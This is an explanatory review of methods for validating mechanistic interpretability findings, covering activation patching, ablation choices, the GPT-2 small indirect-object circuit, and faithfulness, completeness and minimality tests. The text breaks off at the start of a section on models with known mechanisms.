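# Validating mechanistic interpretability findings: broader data and the standards for describing a mechanism

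## Circuits, ablation and the indirect-object example

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that together produce it. These parts and steps are the behaviour's mechanism. Engineers design how a network trains, but nobody writes the steps it ends up using, so researchers have to recover them afterwards, somewhat as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Validating a finding means testing whether the network works as a proposed mechanism describes, and on which inputs.

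Such tests matter because the evidence for a proposed mechanism is often narrow. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers typically analyse a mechanism only on the prompt format they used to find it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the field's main limitations still include incomplete explanations and interventions that work in one setting but fail in another.

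### A transformer drawn as a graph

Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

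Inside the model, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that initially encodes the token and its position and changes from layer to layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights. Where the weight is large, the head "attends to" that position and brings over a transformed copy of the residual stream there. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

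Heads and MLPs both read from the residual stream, taking its current contents as input, and write to it by adding their output. As Barez and colleagues explain, the stream after any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus the output of every head and MLP so far, ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

This addition lets researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge is one component's output entering another's input. A component's input is a sum with one term for each earlier component, and each term can count as a separate connection. An MLP in layer 2 thus connects to a head in layer 9 directly, as well as indirectly through the components in between. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019.

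A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. In practice, researchers define the behaviour by a dataset of inputs and a score on the outputs. They also choose how finely to divide the graph. Some give each token position its own node, some go down to single neurons, and many recent studies use "features", patterns of activation that a second trained network extracts from the one being studied. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the smallest subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one.

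### Patching and ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activation (the output it produces on a given input) and measuring how the model's answer changes. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the same MLP's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that MLP's output carries information that separates the two landmarks. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the model the information matters.

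The two prompts use the same language and grammar, and both ask for a place. Patching between them cannot reveal the components that handle these shared features, because those components behave alike in both runs. A patching result is therefore always about the difference between two sets of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it does not support claims about the model's behaviour on other prompts.

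The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the original shows which components the model needs to maintain the behaviour, while copying from the original into the altered prompt shows which are enough to restore it. The results can differ when two components can each produce the behaviour alone. Breaking either one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who runs only that test will conclude that neither matters. Restoring either one in the altered run brings the behaviour back, so testing each in turn identifies both.

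Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Three versions are common. Suppose a component outputs 2, 4 and 9 on three prompts, and a researcher ablates it on the first. Zero ablation replaces the 2 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with 5, the average of the three outputs. Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on a randomly chosen prompt, say 9. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write these replacement values as 0, the expected value of A(X′), and A(X′), respectively, where A is the component's activation and X′ is an input drawn independently of the current one.

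Each choice has a drawback. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on an earlier one having roughly its usual average. The mean avoids that problem, but in the toy case it is 5, a value the component never produces on the three prompts. Using the mean also erases only what varies across prompts, so if a head signals "this is a name" on every prompt in the reference set, the average preserves that signal. Resampling uses values that do occur, but it brings in information about another input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferred to swap in activations from other inputs, citing the argument that zeros and means push the network too far from states it could reach. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, computes several checks instead of one score because the verdict on a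 circuit depends on the ablation, and changing the ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

### Automated discovery

Testing tens of thousands of edges by hand is slow, so several algorithms now automate the search. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the activation on one edge at a time with its value on an altered prompt. If the model's predictions barely change, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges.

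Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those thousands of separate tests with an estimate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes a version that approximates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes, and keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. The estimate is rough. In the small model where Syed and colleagues compared it with real patching, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), although the method recovered previously published circuits well.

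The gradient can also be zero at the original input even when a larger change would have a clear effect, and EAP then gives an important edge a score of zero. To avoid this, EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several blends of the original and altered inputs (five in their experiments). The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues includes all three methods, along with newer ones that learn which edges to drop or that trace features on a single prompt.

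### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Here the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject of the second clause, and his name has already appeared twice. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model carries out a three-step algorithm:

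1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Their prompts came from 15 templates, each usable with the first two names in either order. A program filled the gaps from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects, all of them one token long. For each prompt they calculated the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (such as "Mary") minus that of the wrong one ("John"). The exponential of this difference is the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts the full model's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

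They found the circuit by working back from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen later component. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes.

| Head type | Number | Role in the example sentence |
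|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the repeat by this second route |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
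| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers fail |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength. It is good for the name movers, which placed on average 59% of their attention on the indirect object. In a separate test of what they copy, the name they received was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate token and induction heads, Wang and colleagues listed further checks that they had omitted for lack of time.

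The three-step algorithm involves removing a name, but the S-inhibition heads mostly suppress a position in the sentence. Their output carries two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from prompts that reversed one signal or both. They found that the logit difference was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal counts as 1 in its original form and −1 when reversed.

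When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads made up for the loss. This is a real-model example of the case where two components can each do the job.

To score the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside it and left its own 26 heads running. They replaced the ablated heads' outputs with means over prompts built from the same template but with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. The resulting logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. However, the experiment left every MLP in place, since the study concerned attention heads only. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1 and the model favoured the wrong name. The 87% therefore includes the contribution of MLPs whose role in the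 task nobody had explained.

Researchers still use the task as a test case. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium with small differences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the task in GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and the results can be compared with existing literature.

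But the 87% covers only sentences in which one name occurs twice and the other once, so it doesn't show whether the circuit holds on inputs unlike the ones that revealed it. Wang and colleagues also tried the full model on prompts that repeat both names, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The three-step algorithm can't produce an answer for these prompts, since removing the repeated names removes both, but GPT-2 small still ranked the right name higher about 77% of the time. The score also doesn't test the labels in the table, because it depends only on which heads the researchers keep and which they ablate. It would be 87% whatever job anyone had assigned to the S-inhibition heads, so it can't show whether the description matches what the network does.

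## What a claim about a mechanism asserts

The claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with a circuit of 26 heads has at least six elements, and evidence for one can leave the others untested.

| Element | In the indirect-object study |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Scoring the right name above the wrong one, as measured by the average logit difference |
| Inputs | English sentences that a program built from 15 templates |
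| Model | GPT-2 small |
| Parts | 26 attention heads and the connections between them |
| Operations | What each class of head does, such as copying a name or signalling a repeat |
| Uniqueness | Whether this is the only mechanism at work or one of several |

The choice of score limits what a circuit can explain. The logit difference compares only two names, but GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49% on these sentences. A circuit that fully accounted for the logit difference would explain why the model scores "Mary" above "John", but not necessarily why it predicts a name rather than "the" or "his".

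### Four strengths of the same claim

Wang and colleagues claimed that their circuit implements the three-step algorithm. A reader could take less than that from their study, or more:

1. These heads matter. On the templated sentences, ablating them changes GPT-2 small's logit difference.
2. These heads suffice. On the same sentences, GPT-2 small keeps most of its logit difference when every other head is off.
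3. These heads carry out this algorithm. GPT-2 small gets the templated sentences right because some of the heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the name movers copy the name that remains.
4. This is how language models do it. Other models, on ordinary text, find the indirect object by the same steps.

The first claim needs an ablation that lowers the score, and preferably a check that the damage is specific to the task. For example, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ranks heads by how much ablating them hurts performance on one kind of prompt, minus the most it hurts performance on any other kind. An ablation that has no effect is weak evidence against the claim, because backup heads can compensate for the ablated ones, as they did for the name movers.

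The second claim needs the reverse experiment, which produced the circuit's 87% score. That score depends on the MLPs, and it doesn't show that the full model relies only on these heads.

For the third claim, researchers need evidence about what the heads compute, which they can get by testing predictions on new inputs. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, the extra sentence that repeats Mary's name should confuse it, while an extra sentence about John should not. Adding the sentence about Mary cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23. With the sentence about John, which Wang and colleagues used as a control, the difference was 3.64. These results support the duplicate-detection step but don't show which heads perform it. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

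A head's known role elsewhere is weaker evidence of what it does in a given circuit. Earlier work described induction heads as continuing a repeated pattern by raising the score of B after A B … A. In this circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works.

The fourth claim needs a sample of models, a sample of ordinary text and a definition of "the same mechanism". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five senses of that phrase, such as same function and same position. Wang and colleagues didn't make the fourth claim. They compared their study to work on model organisms in biology, where detailed knowledge of one species can lead to discoveries about others.

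### Testing the operation

Quirke examined how far the usual evidence for a head's role supports a claim of the third kind. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five kinds of short problem, including arithmetic and clock times. Quirke asked four questions about the heads:

- Does ablating the head damage the model's answers?
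- Can a simple classifier read the task from the head's activation?
- Does restoring the original activation repair the damage on the same prompt?
- Does moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model perform the first operation?

On clock-time problems in Qwen, ablating a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation across the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. This might suggest that the head holds the instruction "add" or "subtract".

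Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but the equivalent rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The patch had carried over the general context of the source prompt, with no sign of a specific operation, though the first result alone would have looked like success.

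No head in the study passed all four tests, but such a head could still exist, because the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. The transfer test could also miss an operation that is there. Adding a vector known to encode a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified, but the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction.

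Moving a head's output into another prompt also tests some roles better than others. A name mover head copies whatever it attends to, so moving its output would transfer a name, not the copying operation. Failing the test counts against the claim that a head's output carries an instruction that works in other prompts, but a head can have a real role without carrying such an instruction.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

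*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on an account from the philosophy of science in which a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. A list of 26 heads supplies only the entities. The activities are what the heads do, and the organisation includes connections such as the S-inhibition heads writing to the name movers' queries. Williams and colleagues add that the search for a mechanism typically starts with a careful description of the phenomenon, including edge cases and the ways it breaks down. Behavioural tests like the extra sentences about Mary and John are therefore part of that search.

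*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a valid explanation. The explanation must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false. The indirect-object account falls short of the third condition because it leaves the role of the MLPs unexplained.

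They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit measures only behavioural faithfulness.

Several explanations may pass the four conditions. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that appeared to have valid explanations of the same model, although the mechanisms contradicted each other. To choose in such cases, they propose a list of "explanatory virtues", features that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three the most important:

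- Simplicity, which they measure by counting the entities an explanation mentions, by the length of its description, or by the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- Fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had access to when they devised it.
- Being hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if it is a local maximum of log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability it gives to the data already in hand and k(E) is its complexity. No small edit then improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

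Another virtue is co-explanation, the degree to which an explanation ties separate observations together. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability an explanation gives to all the data jointly divided by the product of the probabilities it gives to each observation alone. Suppose an explanation gives a head a 50% chance of mattering on each of two tasks, but implies that it matters on both or neither. If the head matters on both, the joint probability is 0.5, the product is 0.25, and the co-explanation score is log 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit research well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on co-explanation, fruitfulness and general laws, partly because researchers tend to study circuits one at a time.

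These criteria don't yet produce verdicts that everyone must accept. Accuracy can conflict with simplicity, and the three measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Without an agreed k(E), nobody can settle whether one explanation is harder to vary than another.

Researchers also disagree more fundamentally about what they are looking for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which a good account should match. Williams and colleagues question whether any single way of dividing up a network is the true one. Biologists explain an organism through organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose, and no one level is the mechanism more than the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, since they accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. On either view, researchers who make a claim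 about "the mechanism" need to name the level they are describing.

### The causal ladder and the first audit

Causal inference offers another way to match claims with evidence. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions into three rungs. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

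| Rung | Question | What a "yes" supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | Whether the model computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, or works on new attacks |
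| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse? | The change would have worked on this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher rung. Ablation and patching give evidence about interventions, which is the kind of evidence the first two indirect-object claims need. Calling the circuit "the mechanism" also suggests that the heads are necessary and that no other circuit could produce the behavior. Even evidence from the right rung may fit more than one explanation, which is a problem of identifiability.

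Joshi and colleagues classify necessity on a particular input as a counterfactual, which requires deciding what to hold fixed. For example, the name movers seem barely necessary if the backup heads can respond to their ablation, but the same ablation would probably do much more damage if a researcher froze the backup heads at their normal activity. They leave open when patching a transformer answers a counterfactual question in their strict sense.

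They also audited how often published claims go beyond what their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read 50 papers and extracted 186 claims. It assigned a rung to the method behind each claim and a rung to the claim's wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as the top rung. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% were worded at a higher rung than their method (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). Most of these gaps were a single rung, typically because a paper described patching results in language that implied a unique or complete mechanism.

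The figure depends heavily on the annotator. When seven language models classified the same claims from a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell to 42%. The models' agreement on the rung of each claim's wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This missed the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance, although agreement on the rung of the method reached 0.66. The models had probably all learned from the same interpretability papers, so their agreement may overstate how reliable the labels are.

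Wording is also hard to classify. The audit did not lower a claim's rung for a hedge such as "may encode", and "the circuit" may just mean the circuit that the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues excused cases that rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47%. Their paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently. The audit's codebook puts it on the top rung, but the checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an association. The audit shows that many papers use language that readers could take to claim more than the experiments established, but Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

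Some researchers would judge interpretability by practical success on well-chosen test tasks, without requiring a uniquely correct account of the network. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and that researchers must rule out other explanations of the success to know when it will.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on the identification assumptions that authors leave unstated. These are conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data, and economists routinely state theirs. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal route, patching doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel route, and the score captures the property of interest. A good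 faithfulness score doesn't show that any of these assumptions holds.

Their first audit covered ten papers chosen to span four kinds of method. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three more added caveats but still didn't separate the score from the assumptions. One person coded a hand-picked sample, so the results can't show how common the practice is.

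In the second audit, two human coders assessed 30 papers but saw only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a dedicated section, so finding none in the 30 papers adds almost nothing to the first audit, although Lin and Liu treat it as a robust finding. They counted either 19 or 26 papers as substituting a score for assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders. Agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on substitution.

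The proposed norm doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
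5. discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Wang and colleagues designed a test for redundant circuits in the indirect-object study and reported that their own circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Lin and Liu, who apply the norm to this study, are therefore too harsh when they fault Wang and colleagues for never engaging with the possibility of parallel routes. Following the norm would still have helped readers by gathering the assumptions in one place, next to the consequences if they fail.

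One objection is that interpretability is engineering and needn't meet the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that those standards don't apply to authors who avoid causal language. They also take seriously the worry that assumption sections will become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from box-ticking.

Even a careful section can't record what other researchers find later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for a shared platform where researchers can add critiques and replications at any time, and for systems that track which arguments each claim depends on. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

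## Tests of a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the indirect-object circuit by three criteria that researchers still use. A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model when everything outside it is switched off. It is complete if it includes every part the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it includes no part that researchers could remove without hurting its performance. None of these criteria covers what the parts compute, so researchers test that with other methods, such as causal scrubbing.

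### The formulas

Let m(C) be the average score, such as the logit difference, when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C. M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, where they ablate everything.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap |m(M) − m(C)|, which was 0.46 for their circuit. Later studies often report one of two ratios:

- the plain ratio, m(C) / m(M)
- the normalised score, (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

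The 87% for the indirect-object circuit is a plain ratio, the circuit's score divided by the full model's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a normalised score, which first subtracts the score of a fully ablated model (the empty circuit) from both. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 2. The plain ratio is 3/4, or 75%, but the normalised score is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 50%. If the empty circuit scored 3, the plain ratio would still be 75% but the normalised score would be 0, because the circuit would do no better than the fully ablated model.

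An empty circuit can score well because guessing often succeeds. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example in which the language model Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options. Mean ablation of the whole model left its accuracy near 33%, the rate for guessing. Resampling ablation brought it to 0% because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about a different sport. A circuit with 33% accuracy would therefore have a normalised score of about 0 under mean ablation but well above 0 under resampling ablation.

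The normalised score becomes unreliable when the empty circuit does nearly as well as the full model, because the denominator is then close to zero. *CircuitKIT* marks the score as invalid in that case and when the empty circuit does better than the full model.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the behaviour alone. C₁ by itself is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only C₁ leaves out half of what the model does. Their completeness criterion therefore requires the gap |m(C \ K) − m(M \ K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit, where "\ K" means that researchers also ablate K. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still succeeds through C₂, so the gap is large and C₁ fails the test.

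A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. Wang and colleagues then used a greedy search, adding heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The model must therefore have mechanisms for doing the task that the circuit lacks. The subsets found by the greedy search usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not identify these other mechanisms.

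A check that needs less compute is to ablate the whole circuit once and measure how much of the behaviour remains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also calls this completeness, and computes it by replacing C in the normalised formula with everything outside the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 0. This check catches an independent duplicate such as C₂, but it could miss a backup that relies on the circuit. For example, if the backup name movers need the S-inhibition heads, ablating the entire circuit would also disable the backup name movers, so the check wouldn't reveal that the circuit had left them out.

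Circuits often become faithful before they become complete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the target word. Ablating the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases, which suggests that other pathways also supported the word in the remaining cases.

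A circuit C is minimal if every component v in it has some set K of other components in C for which |m(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − m(C \ K)| is large. K is needed because removing one of two duplicates, such as C₁ and C₂, has little effect while the other is still active. In the indirect-object circuit, every head passed with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

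They also scored a naive circuit of only 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### Scores above 1

The best possible faithfulness ratio is 1 because the whole graph scores 1, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out. A circuit that scores 1.3 differs from the model as much as one that scores 0.7. It scores above 1 because it leaves out components that, on balance, lower the score. For example, dropping the two negative name movers should raise the logit difference, but the circuit would then omit something the model does.

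A circuit can outperform the full model and still be an incomplete explanation of it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a set of 189 heads that, on their own, did better than the intact model on both kinds of label tested. A random set of about the same size did worse than the intact model, so the 189 heads clearly matter to the task. But a full explanation would also have to include whatever makes the intact model do worse than these heads alone.

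In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help with a task, so a higher score is better. Others want to find the whole algorithm, including the components that hurt performance, so any distance from 1 is an error. *MIB* uses a separate metric for each goal.

An average of 1 can also hide large errors in both directions. If a circuit scores 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, its average is 1 even though it matches the model on none of them. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit's scores varied widely across prompts, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few. They recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

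Even the order of averaging affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking each prompt's ratio first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues took the ratios first and got substantially higher percentages for the same circuit.

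### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in the size of the parts they ablated, the replacement values, the token positions and whether they ablated the circuit or everything else. Miller and colleagues then varied these choices on the indirect-object circuit:

| Change | Effect on faithfulness |
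|---|---|
| Ablate single connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ablate at all token positions, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the indirect object second, not first | Higher |

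In the original study, Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular token positions. Ablating at that level is the closest test of their proposal, and it gave a median well over 100%. If they had run this test, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different connections.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation preserves the signal that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also include the parts that produce that signal. Either ablation is a valid choice, but a circuit's score under one doesn't measure how well it performs the task defined by the other.

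### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

A score of 87% also needs something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned versions of the three criteria into statistical tests.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher about half the time, so the null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model will fail.

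The independence test ablates the circuit and compares the remaining model's score with the intact model's score on each prompt. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two scores should be statistically independent. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between them with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships, then shuffled the scores many times to see how often chance alone would produce a dependence as strong.

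Their minimality test looks for edges that do no more than irrelevant ones:

1. Remove one edge from the circuit and record the average change in score.
2. Add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the newly added edges and record that change. Repeat this at least 1,000 times to learn what removing an irrelevant edge does.
3. Test whether the original edge had a larger effect than 90% of the random ones. If the data reject this, the edge is unnecessary.

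One unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail, after a correction for testing many edges.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were synthetic circuits in models that other researchers had built to run a known program, and the other four came from trained transformers. Three of these four are the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence; the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function; and the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes a span of years with a later year.

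| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Synthetic: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass (but see below) |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four circuits from trained models came close to equivalence. The indirect-object circuit outperformed the model on 24% of prompts, and the others did so on 10% or fewer. The docstring circuit's minimality result is unclear, because the paper's main text lists it as a pass but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges differed significantly from random ones.

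Passing either of the first two tests means only that the null hypothesis was not rejected, which can happen because there are too few data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference. The induction circuit may have passed the independence test because its dataset had only 40 text sequences. The circuit's measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimal places as for the docstring and indirect-object circuits, which failed the test.

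The failures on minimality were often mild. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about 50% from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, built from random paths between input and output. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Outperforming random circuits rules out luck, but it is not a demanding standard. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outperformed every one of 100 random edge sets of equal size.

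The reverse comparison was less clear. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit from the rest of the model. But for the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened when activations were replaced with those from altered prompts, but not when they were set to zero. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

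### Models with a known mechanism

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so when two tests disagree there, researchers can't tell which is right. They therefore also build models whose mechanism they know in advance.

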